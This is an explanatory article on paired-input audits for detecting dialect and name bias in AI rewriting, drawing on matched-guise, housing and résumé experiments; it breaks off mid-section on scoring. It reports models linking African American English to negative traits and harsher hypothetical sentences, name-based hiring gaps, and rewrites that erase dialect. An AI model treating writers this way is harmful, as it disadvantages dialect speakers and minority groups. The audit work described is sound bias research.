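# Paired-input audits for detecting dialect and identity bias in AI rewriting

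## What a paired audit of AI rewriting tests

A paired-input audit of AI rewriting tests for bias in how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, edits people's writing. The auditor gives the model two versions of a text that have the same content but differ in a feature that signals something about the writer, such as a name, a pronoun or the grammar of a dialect. The model edits both under the same instruction, and the auditor checks whether the edited texts differ in ways that the instruction does not justify. Social scientists first used the method on people, sending employers matched applications under different names.

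A rewrite here means a model's edited version of a text that someone gave it. Examples include polishing an email, correcting its grammar and cutting a résumé down to a summary. People often use chatbots for this. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify their own text, a category that includes critique and translation as well as editing. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text.

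Someone who asks for an edit gets one version back and can't compare it with what another person would have received. If a chatbot turned one tenant's enquiry into a confident letter and another's into an apologetic one, each tenant would probably see an improvement on the original and send it. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, warn that subtle biases tied to users' names could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate "even if they are undetected by any single user". When a recruiter asks for a summary of a job applicant, the applicant is even less able to notice bias because they may never see the summary.

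### One message to a landlord

Take a tenant in an American city who wants to view a flat and drafts this message to the landlord:

> Hi, I'm writing about the two-bedroom on Maple Street. My sister is moving in with me and she is usually at work until six, so we can only come see it in the evening. We don't have any pets.

The tenant pastes it into a chatbot and asks for something more professional. The draft is in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools teach and that readers expect in formal writing. A tenant who speaks African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many African Americans use, might have written:

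> Hi, I'm writing about the two-bedroom on Maple Street. My sister moving in with me and she be at work until six, so we can only come see it in the evening. We don't have no pets.

An auditor can build two tests from this material. The first compares the SAE message with the AAE message. The second compares two copies of the SAE message that differ only in the name at the bottom, "Emily" or "Lakisha". Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these names in a 2004 hiring experiment to suggest a white and a Black applicant. The auditor gives the model every version with the same request.

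The auditor makes two inputs from an original message, called the base text. The two inputs form a pair, which the auditor intends to be equivalent except for one cue, a feature that signals the writer's group. The cue is the signature in one test and the dialect in the other.

### How a pair removes differences of content

The auditor sends the two members of the pair to the model separately, so that the first rewrite cannot influence the second, and scores both rewrites on the same scale. Politeness from 1 to 7 would do as an example. Subtracting one score from the other gives the difference for that pair. The auditor repeats this with many base texts, and the average of the differences is the gap:

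$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{A} - Y_i^{B}\right)$$

Here $Y_i^{A}$ and $Y_i^{B}$ are the scores of the two rewrites from base text $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose each score is the sum of a contribution $c_i$ from the message's content, a contribution from the cue ($a$ or $b$), and chance. Subtracting one score from the other removes $c_i$, which is the same in both, and leaves $a - b$ plus noise. The noise shrinks as $n$ grows.

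In an invented example, the rewrites of three messages, about a viewing, a broken heater and a late deposit, score 6, 3 and 5 when Emily signs the messages and 5, 2 and 5 when Lakisha does. The average gap is two-thirds of a point. The heater message scores low under both names, perhaps because a complaint is hard to make gracious, but this doesn't affect the gap because both names sign the same message. If an auditor instead compared messages that real Emilys and real Lakishas had sent, and one group had more broken heaters, that group's rewrites would score lower for that reason alone.

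A chatbot can answer the same input differently each time, so a difference within one pair may be due to chance. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for project ideas, to which ChatGPT replied with either education projects or engineering projects. If a woman's name and a man's name each get education projects half the time, then by chance the woman will get education and the man engineering in one pair in four, and the reverse will happen in another one in four. A single pair of the first kind looks like sexism, but over many pairs the two kinds cancel out. The auditor therefore records the direction of each difference instead of only counting how often the rewrites differ.

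The model of three added parts also assumes that a cue has the same effect on every message, but the effect may vary. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the project request, the distribution of replies became the same for both names. The gap an audit measures is therefore an average over its particular messages, and an auditor who wants to know about letters to landlords needs to include many such letters.

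### Two designs

The signature test changes an identity cue and keeps the text identical, while the dialect test changes the language of the text and keeps its content equivalent. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used both designs to study advice. For the name cue, they put a line of stored memory, such as "User name is Tyrone", before an unaltered question about unexplained weight loss. For the dialect cue, they had a language model translate the question, so that "I have had" became "I done had".

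A gap in the signature test is easy to trace to its cause. The two inputs are identical except for the name, which has no bearing on how to ask politely about a two-bedroom. If the body of Lakisha's letter consistently comes out worse, the name caused the difference, although a name may suggest class or age as well as ethnicity. A gap in the dialect test is harder to interpret because the inputs already differ in grammar. How much that matters depends on what the grammatical differences are.

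### Dialect as a system of rules

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular patterns, and SAE is one dialect among others. During a public dispute over a California school board's recognition of AAE, the Linguistic Society of America described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), and called the label "broken English" incorrect and demeaning. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) defines AAE as a patterned variety spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. The paper calls SAE "White Mainstream English" because "standard" implies that other varieties fall short.

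The tenant's AAE message contains three forms that linguists have described in detail. "My sister moving in with me" drops the copula, the verb *be* where it links a subject to what follows. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online reference with recordings of speakers, gives the rule that speakers can leave out *is* and *are*, but never *am*. The message still opens with "I'm writing" because "I writing" would be a mistake in AAE.

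"She be at work until six" uses habitual *be*, which marks something that happens repeatedly. SAE has no verb form for this and needs an adverb, so the other version has "usually." Janice Jackson tested whether five- and six-year-olds understood the difference, using a picture in which Elmo eats cookies while Cookie Monster, who is known for eating them, has none. When asked who *is* eating cookies, speakers of both varieties picked Elmo. When asked who *be* eating cookies, most of the AAE speakers picked Cookie Monster, while most of the SAE speakers still picked Elmo.

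The last sentence, "We don't have no pets", shows negative concord, in which the verb and the indefinite word after it both mark the same negation. ORAAL notes that other vernacular dialects of English also do this, so this form alone is weak evidence of a writer's ethnicity.

Other Englishes have their own rules. Indian English extends the *-ing* form to verbs of knowing and other states, as in "We are knowing each other". *Datapoint Indian English/Wider range of uses of progressive be + V-ing*, an entry in the eWAVE atlas of English varieties, rates this feature as pervasive. In Colloquial Singapore English, *already* at the end of a sentence marks a change of state. *A syntactic universal in a contact language* gives the example "Mary live in New Orleans already", which means that she lives there now and did not before. Changing this to "Mary already lives in New Orleans" would produce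 good SAE but lose part of the meaning. The landlord's message could lose meaning in the same way if a model changed "she be at work until six" to "she is at work until six", which reads as a remark about today.

### Why the dialect pair is harder to read

The first difficulty is that the instruction "Make this more professional" can lead the model to change the features that distinguish the two inputs. If both drafts end up as the same SAE letter, the AAE writer's draft has been edited more heavily and sounds less like its author. Whether that counts as equal depends on the standard of equality, which people disagree about. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an Indian office phrase, "Kindly do the needful", that is rewritten as "Please complete the task". The rewrite keeps the request but loses the respect for a superior that "kindly"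 conveys in Indian English. The user had asked for help with tone and may not notice this loss.

A second difficulty is that the two inputs may differ in more than dialect. Translation drift is an unintended change in meaning, tone or formality when someone translates a text into another dialect. Deas and colleagues had four AAE speakers rewrite AAE texts in mainstream English, keeping meaning and tone as close as possible. The originals still averaged 0.33 words from a list of offensive terms, compared with 0.25 in the mainstream versions. If an auditor gave those pairs to a chatbot and got politer rewrites of the mainstream versions, some of the difference would come from the translators. Newer collections also contain drift. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had three native AAE speakers check translations made by a language model, and still reports that its measure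 of bias excludes most, but not all, of the remaining drift.

Even a perfect translation leaves a difference in form. Tonneau and colleagues scored their prompts with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and found that putting a question into AAE lowered its grade level. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. One of their three models, OLMo2-7B, never classified the user as Black from AAE text, yet dialect shifted its answers more than those of the other two. A dialect gap can therefore arise with no sign that the model has inferred who is writing, which matters when looking for the cause. The answers in that study were yes, no or a salary figure, so the result may not carry over to open-ended editing.

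### Treatment, results and decisions

A gap measures unequal treatment of a cue, which is how much the rewrite changes when the cue changes and the rest is held as steady as possible. Unequal results between groups are how much worse one group's rewrites turn out across all the messages its members send. Tonneau and colleagues point out that how unequal treatment translates into unequal results depends on how often each group uses the cue. Suppose that AAE drafts get rewrites one point worse than SAE drafts, and that 30% of one group's messages are in AAE against 2% of another's. If nothing else differs, the groups' average results differ by $1 \times (0.30 - 0.02) = 0.28$ points. The effect of a bias triggered by names is similarly diluted, because the bias can only operate where the model has the name. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in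 about 15% of chats.

A model can also produce unequal results without a name gap. It could return identical letters for Emily and Lakisha and still serve Black users worse on average, if it handled AAE badly and they were more likely than other users to write in it. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since swapping names on a fixed text misses differences in how groups write. Finding no gap on the signature test is therefore no evidence of how a model will do on the dialect test.

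Both tests concern the help that a writer receives, whereas much of the older research on algorithmic bias concerns decisions about a person, such as whom to shortlist for a job or lend to. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness in the first case first-person and in the second third-person, and remark that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) studies judgements about people. The models it tested had to associate dialect speakers with traits and make decisions about them, and they showed stereotyped bias on most of the traits. A model might be biased in such judgements but not in editing a dialect speaker's letter, or the reverse, so each needs its own test.

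A decision is also an outcome in itself, whereas the outcome of a rewrite depends on how a reader responds. The landlord on Maple Street may answer a stiff letter as readily as a warm one, or may judge the applicant by the name in the signature. Eloundou and colleagues could not determine the real-world effect of the differences they measured, and an auditor who compares only the two rewrites has the same limitation. Finding out whether the difference between the letters makes anyone less likely to get a viewing would take an experiment on landlords.

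## The résumé and telephone experiments behind the method

People who audit language models borrowed their designs from experiments done on landlords and employers decades before chatbots existed. Linguists and sociologists telephoned landlords in different dialects, while economists sent employers résumés under different names. The researchers could never hold everything constant except the dialect or name, and the factors they couldn't control differed from one design to the next.

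### One speaker in two languages

Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, wanted to know what listeners thought of people who spoke French or English. In 1960 he and three colleagues recorded bilinguals speaking both languages, so that differences between speakers' voices would not affect the comparison. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four men each read a two-and-a-half-minute philosophical passage, once in French and once in English. The researchers added two filler voices, alternated the languages and told listeners they would hear ten men. Listeners rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and kindness.

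Each man's two recordings, called guises, had the same voice and the same content, so Lambert attributed differences in the ratings to attitudes towards the languages. The English guises got better ratings on many traits, even from French-speaking listeners. Linguists call this method the matched-guise test, the precursor of the dialect pair in an AI audit.

The test depends on the speaker being equally natural in both guises. Lambert's team also tried to keep listeners from recognising a voice the second time they heard it. Soukup points out that the team gave no direct evidence that this worked, and she doubts that it is necessary. She once tried out a test on a man in Oman whose aunt had recorded the guises. He recognised her but still rated her as sounding much less educated in Baluchi, a minority language, than in Arabic. A single listener is weak evidence, but his ratings show that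 someone can know who is speaking and still react to the language.

### Three dialects on the telephone

John Baugh, a linguist then at Stanford University, used the matched guise to study the housing market after his own experiences trying to rent a flat near San Francisco. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes the experiment. Baugh is African American, grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, and could speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. He found landlords through newspaper advertisements and rang each one three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He gave a different name and return number each time, but began every call with "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper."

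The percentage of calls that led to an appointment depended heavily on where the flat was:

| Area | White share of population | SAE | AAE | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7 | 57.6 | 79.3 | 61.9 |
| Oakland | 32.5 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| Palo Alto | 84.9 | 63.1 | 48.3 | 31.9 |
| Woodside | 94.7 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

In Woodside, Baugh got an appointment 41 percentage points less often in AAE than in SAE, while in East Palo Alto he got one 22 points more often in AAE. The average gap across all areas, weighted by number of calls, is about seven points in favour of SAE, which hides both results. An audit of AI rewriting can hide such differences too if it pools kinds of message that the model treats differently.

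Purnell and colleagues compare each rate with 50%, which they treat as the chance rate. This benchmark is odd because an unbiased landlord with a flat to let has no reason to turn away half of all callers. The comparison between dialects is more informative because the same man called the same landlords in each dialect.

Using one speaker removed voice differences between callers, but Baugh knew which dialect he was speaking and what the study was about. If he expected a refusal when he used AAE, he may have sounded less hopeful or given up sooner, and the paper specifies only the opening line of the calls. He might also have exaggerated the dialects. To check the guises, the researchers played recordings of them, mixed with those of 20 other speakers, to 421 Stanford students. The students identified the intended group 84% of the time for AAE, 91% for Chicano English and 86% for SAE, much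 as they did for the other speakers. The guises were therefore probably convincing, but the test doesn't rule out exaggeration, because people would also recognise a caricature easily.

A further test suggests that the guises differed in strength. Fifty students at the University of Delaware heard only the word "hello" and had to choose among the three dialects. They identified Baugh's Chicano English correctly 80% of the time but his AAE only 46% of the time, mistaking it for SAE almost as often. Purnell and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the low appointment rates for Chicano English that Hispanic callers face more discrimination than Black callers. Baugh's Chicano English may have been easier to recognize.

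### Accent, grammar and gender

Baugh's opening line has the same words and grammar in every dialect, so the landlord could identify the dialect only from pronunciation. The tenant's message about Maple Street is written, so only its grammar can mark it as AAE. An experiment in Philadelphia comes closer to separating the effects of pronunciation and grammar.

The sociologist Douglas Massey ran the telephone experiment in spring 1999 with undergraduates on his research methods course, and published it with Garvey Lundy, a postdoctoral fellow. *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets* (2001) compared men and women who spoke in three ways. White students used middle-class white English. Black students used either standard grammar with a Black accent, or African American English grammar and accent together. According to the Penn Today university news report *University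 of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals*, the students made 474 calls about 79 advertised flats, or six per flat. They worked from a script and gave identical incomes and life histories.

Penn Today's *Speech patterns trigger housing discrimination* gives the percentage of callers whom agents offered a flat to inspect. Among men, it was 76% for white English, 63% for a Black accent and 44% for AAE. Among women, it was 60%, 57% and 38%. A Black accent thus lowered the rate by 13 points for men and 3 for women, and adding AAE grammar lowered it by a further 19 points for both. If the calls were evenly divided, each percentage is based on about 79 calls. With that many calls, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference but would seldom produce a 19-point one.

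The result makes it plausible that grammar alone could affect how a landlord treats a written enquiry. It doesn't settle whether the agents were reacting to ethnicity, since the students' hypothesis was that AAE grammar would signal a lower social class. The script could not give the students the same voice or remove their differing expectations. In an account for PRB (2000), a population research organisation, Massey writes that most white students said they wouldn't have believed the extent of the discrimination beforehand, while Black students were not surprised.

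The callers recorded whether they got a viewing, whether agents raised credit history, and what application fees they faced. Agents brought up credit history unprompted with 3% of the white men and 23% of the women who used AAE, and the women's application fees averaged $32 more than the white men's. A count of viewings would miss such differences between two callers who were both told that a flat was available.

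Bavan (2007), in *Does Housing Discrimination Exist Based on the "Color" of an Individual's Voice?*, reached a different result with a larger dataset, the telephone records from a national study by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. In that study, matched testers of different races enquired about homes in 20 metropolitan areas. Testers of every group had about a 97% chance of getting an appointment, with no significant difference by race. This is good evidence about the testers' race in those calls but weak evidence about dialect, because the organisers picked testers for their race and not for how they spoke, so some Black testers may have sounded no different from white ones. Bavan also counted only the final call to each agent, so an agent who ignored a tester's first two messages and answered the third would appear in the data as a success. Ignoring messages was one of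 the ways Philadelphia agents screened callers.

### Names on résumés

Before economists turned to résumés, researchers studied hiring by sending a Black actor and a white actor to apply for the same job. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists the weaknesses of this method. Two people never match in every respect that an employer might care about, a criticism the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had already made. The actors also know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave, and they are expensive to hire. Using paper résumés removes differences in the applicants' manner and the influence of their expectations.

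Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They took the names most distinctive of Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not identify as Black. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name.

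Résumés with white names led to a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, so a white name brought about 50% more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name helped as much as eight more years of experience would. They also found that a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points under a white name and by 0.5 under a Black one, and conclude that Black applicants gain less from better credentials. This second finding is much less certain, because the difference between the two increases is small enough to be due to chance.

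Results for individual employers show why it matters which group a difference favors. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. White applicants did better with 8.4% of employers and Black applicants with 3.5%. Some of these differences are due to chance, as are some differences between single pairs of chatbot replies. Subtracting 3.5% from 8.4% removes much of the effect of chance. Bavan explains that the government's housing studies report this kind of net figure as a lower estimate of discrimination and the figure before subtraction as an upper estimate.

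In the pair described in the previous section, Emily and Lakisha sign the same message to the landlord, so the content is identical. The résumé experiment had to use different applications, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would have detected the experiment. It controlled for content by assigning names at random. Each résumé was equally likely to carry either kind of name, so differences in content evened out over thousands of applications.

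The design had to rely on names to signal ethnicity. Some employers may not have noticed the names or made the intended association, and a name can suggest things besides ethnicity. Many Black Americans do not have such distinctive names, so the gap shows how employers treated certain names rather than the average Black applicant. The experiment also measured callbacks, not job offers.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, starting in 2019. Most jobs received eight applications, in four pairs spaced a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A computer assigned ages, schools and work histories at random, so again the paired applications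 differed in more than the name.

Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names within 30 days, and the rate for applicants with Black names was 2.1 percentage points lower. That gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. Comparing these percentages overstates the change, because employers in the newer study contacted nearly three times as large a share of all applicants, which makes a similar gap in points a smaller percentage of the contact rate. In points, the gap was about two-thirds as large as in 2004.

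Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to compare companies as well. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### From employers to language models

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the matched-guise test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They showed models short texts in AAE or SAE, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The models, which included GPT-4, linked AAE with more negative traits. They also matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black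 people explicitly, the models' associations were much more positive.

Developers have since replaced those models, so the findings are not a guide to current ones. The findings also concern judgements of the writer, as did Lambert's original test. The method applies to rewriting more easily than the results do, since an auditor can keep the matched texts and ask the model for an edit instead of an opinion.

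Résumé experiments used the same method. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modelled an audit of 14 language models on the experiment by Kline and colleagues. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. Each model was given one applicant at a time, at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer instead of sampling from several.

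Only pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. Its gap was therefore

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%$$

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues say that this exceeds the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. The original study reports 2.1, so the two are about equal. The settings were far apart in another way, however: the model said yes to 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted about a quarter.

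Of the 13 later models, released between March 2024 and April 2026, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for having tested 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women and the other two showed no gap.

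Gao and colleagues attribute the change to the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That would fit the pattern, but the study did not test it and included only one model from 2023. The results do show that a language model need not reproduce the bias of human employers, so an auditor should look for a gap in either direction.

An average difference near zero can hide many differences within individual pairs. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, favoured the white name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421. The average difference was negligible, but the model gave different answers in almost 12% of pairs whose members differed only in name. Swapping one white name for another might have changed as many answers. The study didn't test this, so its results don't show how many of the differences were due to ethnicity.

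### How model audits differ from field audits

A field audit samples many decision-makers. The 11,114 jobs in the American study came from a large number of recruiters, so the average gap describes how a group of companies behaved. When Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo, they tested one decision-maker 24,024 times. More job postings would make the estimate for that model more precise but reveal nothing about other models. For conclusions about how language models in general treat names, the sample is 14 models. Still, one popular chatbot edits messages for many tenants, so its bias could affect more people than the bias of a landlord, who affects only the people who contact him.

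The landlords in Baugh's experiment believed they were speaking to a possible tenant, and refusals like theirs keep real people out of flats. The hiring audit only simulated decisions, so a yes from a model led to no interview. A company's screening software might use other instructions and process a whole application, so the audit's results may not apply to it. Rewriting is easier to test realistically, because a tenant who asks a chatbot to make a message more professional receives the same kind of output as an auditor who sends that message, provided that both use the same product and settings. However, a rewriting audit does not measure the landlord's reaction.

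Field researchers can't repeat a trial under identical conditions. By the time Baugh rang in his second dialect, the flat might have gone or the landlord might have grown tired of calls, so he varied the order. Hiring conditions changed during the experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had to stop from March to August 2020 because of the pandemic. An auditor can send a model the same message a hundred times, each in a new conversation with no memory of the last, so Lambert's worry about listeners recognising a voice doesn't apply. The auditor can also send Emily's message twice to measure how much the rewrites differ when the input is the same. This difference is the noise floor. Researchers can't measure it with employers, who can't judge the same application twice as if for the first time. However, a company may update or withdraw the model, and the auditor can then no longer repeat the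 trial.

The cost of audits has fallen at each step. Bertrand and Mullainathan could afford to send thousands of résumés because they didn't have to pay actors. Kline and colleagues first had research assistants fill in applications, then wrote software to submit most of them. Massey told PRB readers that a telephone audit needed only a newspaper or rental guide, a telephone and people who could speak in the right ways. The ethnicity test by Gao and colleagues required 672,672 answers from models, eight times the number of applications in the largest field experiment discussed here, and took up no recruiter's time. With data this cheap, an audit can detect gaps too small to matter, so statistical significance is weaker evidence of importance than it was when every observation required a telephone call.

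AI rewrites are harder to score than these experiments, nearly all of which reduced the main outcome to yes or no. Two researchers will rarely disagree about whether a landlord offered an appointment. But if a chatbot rewrites the Maple Street message once for Emily and once for Lakisha, the two letters will probably differ somewhere even if the name had no effect. One might open with "Dear Sir or Madam" and the other with "Hello", which is a difference in tone. One might keep the detail about the sister's working hours while the other shortens it to "evenings only", removing information the tenant chose to give. An auditor has to decide which differences count, and how much, before calculating any gap.

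## Deciding what an equal rewrite is and how to score it

Whether two rewrites are equal depends on what the auditor compares. An auditor can compare the two rewrites with each other or compare each rewrite with its original draft. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, so the auditor has to settle on a standard of equality before deciding how to score the rewrites.

### Four standards

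The simplest standard is matching outputs, under which the two rewrites should be equally polite, formal and complete, however much the drafts differed. Equal change requires the model to alter both drafts to the same extent. Equal survival requires the model to keep the same share of each writer's dialect markers, which are the words, grammatical forms and politeness formulas characteristic of one variety of English. Equal usefulness requires the rewrites to serve the writers' purposes equally well. For the tenant on Maple Street, that means getting a viewing at a time when the sister can come.

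These standards rarely conflict when only the signature differs. Emily's and Lakisha's drafts are otherwise identical, so a model that returns the same letter to both has also changed both drafts equally and kept the same markers. Eloundou and colleagues argue for matching outputs in this case because a chatbot can't reliably infer someone's gender or ethnicity from a name, and so shouldn't act on the association. They add that one could defend tailoring replies to demographic groups in some contexts, if it made the replies more useful on average. Tailoring seems unlikely to improve a request to view a flat.

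In the dialect test the drafts already differ, and the standards come apart. Suppose the model returns this letter for both the SAE and the AAE draft:

> Hello, I am writing about the two-bedroom on Maple Street. My sister is moving in with me and she is usually at work until six, so we can only view it in the evening. We do not have any pets.

The outputs match, so any score based only on the finished letters will show a gap of zero. But the model changed only the greeting, two contractions and "come see" in the SAE writer's draft, and left the grammar alone. In the AAE writer's draft, it replaced all the dialect markers (the dropped copula, the habitual *be* and the negative concord).

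Now suppose the model gives the AAE draft the same light edit and keeps its grammar: "My sister moving in with me and she be at work until six, so we can only view it in the evening. We do not have no pets." The verdicts reverse:

| Standard | Both drafts become the same letter | Each draft keeps its own grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | Met | Not met, because the grammar differs |
| Equal change | Not met: 7 word edits for SAE, 11 for AAE | Met: 7 word edits each |
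| Equal survival | Not met: SAE loses 0 of 3 forms, AAE loses 3 of 3 | Met: neither loses any |
| Equal usefulness | Met if both writers wanted SAE | Met if the AAE writer wanted to keep the dialect and the landlord doesn't penalise it |

The three SAE forms here are the counterparts of the AAE ones: "is moving", "is usually" and "any".

A model could also meet the standards of matching outputs, equal change and equal survival at once by rewriting both drafts so heavily that neither tenant's grammar is left. Both tenants would lose their voice equally, so an auditor should report how much each one lost as well as the difference between them.

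Matching outputs can hide an error too. In AAE, "she be at work" means she is usually at work. If the model turns it into "she is at work", the AAE writer's letter is as formal as the other one, but the landlord may think it describes only today and suggest four o'clock tomorrow.

### When the user wants standard English

Someone who asks for a more professional message may well want SAE. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English for completing emails but were more open to AAE in casual situations such as text messages, and many wanted an option to switch. The survey covered what a model should write itself, not whether it should convert someone's AAE draft, but an email to a landlord is close to the formal situations it included.

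Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans who used AI writing tools and watched them work with Google Docs and ChatGPT. Many valued the help in sounding professional with colleagues and business contacts. One thought the tools could help people get past automated screening of job applications. But participants also described corrections as hurtful, especially when software underlined Black names as spelling mistakes. An undergraduate objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social networks, and most participants were under 35 with a degree. The interviews therefore show a range of reactions but not how common each one is.

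The practical case for standardising depends on how readers react to dialect. If landlords respond to AAE grammar as the agents in the Philadelphia telephone experiment did, a tenant could lose the flat because a chatbot kept "she be at work" in a letter meant to sound professional.

The case against is that people may choose SAE because they expect to be punished for using anything else. Sandoval and colleagues note that discrimination at work and school gives Black Americans good reason to avoid AAE outside personal settings. A tool that always converts AAE accommodates that discrimination for the writer, often without notice. Navneet and colleagues want writing tools to preserve regional expressions by default and offer a "keep my phrasing" option. Their default would suit a writer who values those expressions, but not a tenant who wants SAE and doesn't notice what the model left in. Survey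 respondents' preference for choice suggests that no single default will suit everyone.

Whether the loss of dialect markers counts as bias depends partly on the instruction. "Make this more professional" arguably allows the model to replace AAE grammar, so lost markers alone are not evidence of bias. "Fix the typos" does not allow it, and "keep my voice" forbids it. None of these instructions permits the model to omit or misstate the sister's working hours. An auditor can write down what each instruction permits before seeing any results, then run the same pairs under several instructions to test whether the model keeps users' dialect when they ask it to.

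### Scoring change and lost markers

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text makes long and short messages comparable:

$$D = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions}}{\text{words in the longer text}}$$

The formal letter above has 40 words. Producing it takes seven edits from the SAE draft ($D = 7/40 = 0.175$) and eleven from the AAE draft ($D = 11/40 = 0.275$). By the standard of equal change, the gap is the difference between these two values, 0.1.

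Edit distance counts every word change equally. Changing "six" to "seven" counts the same as changing "Hi" to "Hello", though only the first makes the letter wrong. The AAE draft also needs more edits than the SAE draft to become any letter in SAE grammar, so a gap in edit distance may only reflect that the model wrote in SAE.

Counting markers is more direct. If a draft contains $M_{\text{draft}}$ dialect markers and the rewrite contains $M_{\text{rewrite}}$, the share erased is

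$$E = \frac{M_{\text{draft}} - M_{\text{rewrite}}}{M_{\text{draft}}}$$

For the AAE draft and the formal letter, $E = (3-0)/3 = 1$. Navneet and colleagues call $E$ the identity erasure rate and compute it by searching texts for 108 expressions from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English.

The score doesn't reflect the loss of any marker that isn't on the list. A simple search can also miscount, because searching for "be" would find both the habitual *be* in "she be at work" and the ordinary one in "she will be at work". Since the formula compares totals, a rewrite that removes one marker and adds another scores zero.

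A marker can also survive in form but not in function, which Navneet and colleagues call false preservation. For example, some rewrites kept the Indian English "kindly", but only as a generic polite word. When they prompted one model, Mistral-7B, to preserve cultural voice, outright removals fell but false preservation rose from 8% to 23%. Scoring by the number of surviving words would count this change as an improvement.

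### Averaging over texts or over markers

An audit's overall erasure rate depends on how the auditor averages. If one message loses all three of its markers and two others each keep their only marker, averaging the rates of the texts gives $(1+0+0)/3 = 33\%$. Pooling the markers gives $3/5 = 60\%$, because the message with the most markers counts for more. If the auditor adds two messages that never had any markers and enters them as zeros, the average over texts drops to 20%, even though the rewrites still erase the same three markers.

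Such figures can differ widely, as they do in the paper by Navneet and colleagues. For the instruction to make a text more professional and grammatical, the paper reports a mean erasure rate of 11.6% over texts, but counted by marker, the models erased 1,657 of a possible 3,120, or 53.1%. The gap probably comes from texts without markers. The corpus has 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so at least 866 texts contained none. By the paper's definition, the rate is undefined for these texts, but the sample sizes in its statistical tests match the full corpus, which suggests that these texts were included in the average as zeros.

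The pooled figure measures how likely a marker is to survive. To measure how much a typical dialect writer loses, an auditor should average the loss across texts, excluding texts that had no markers to begin with.

### Scoring meaning and style

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

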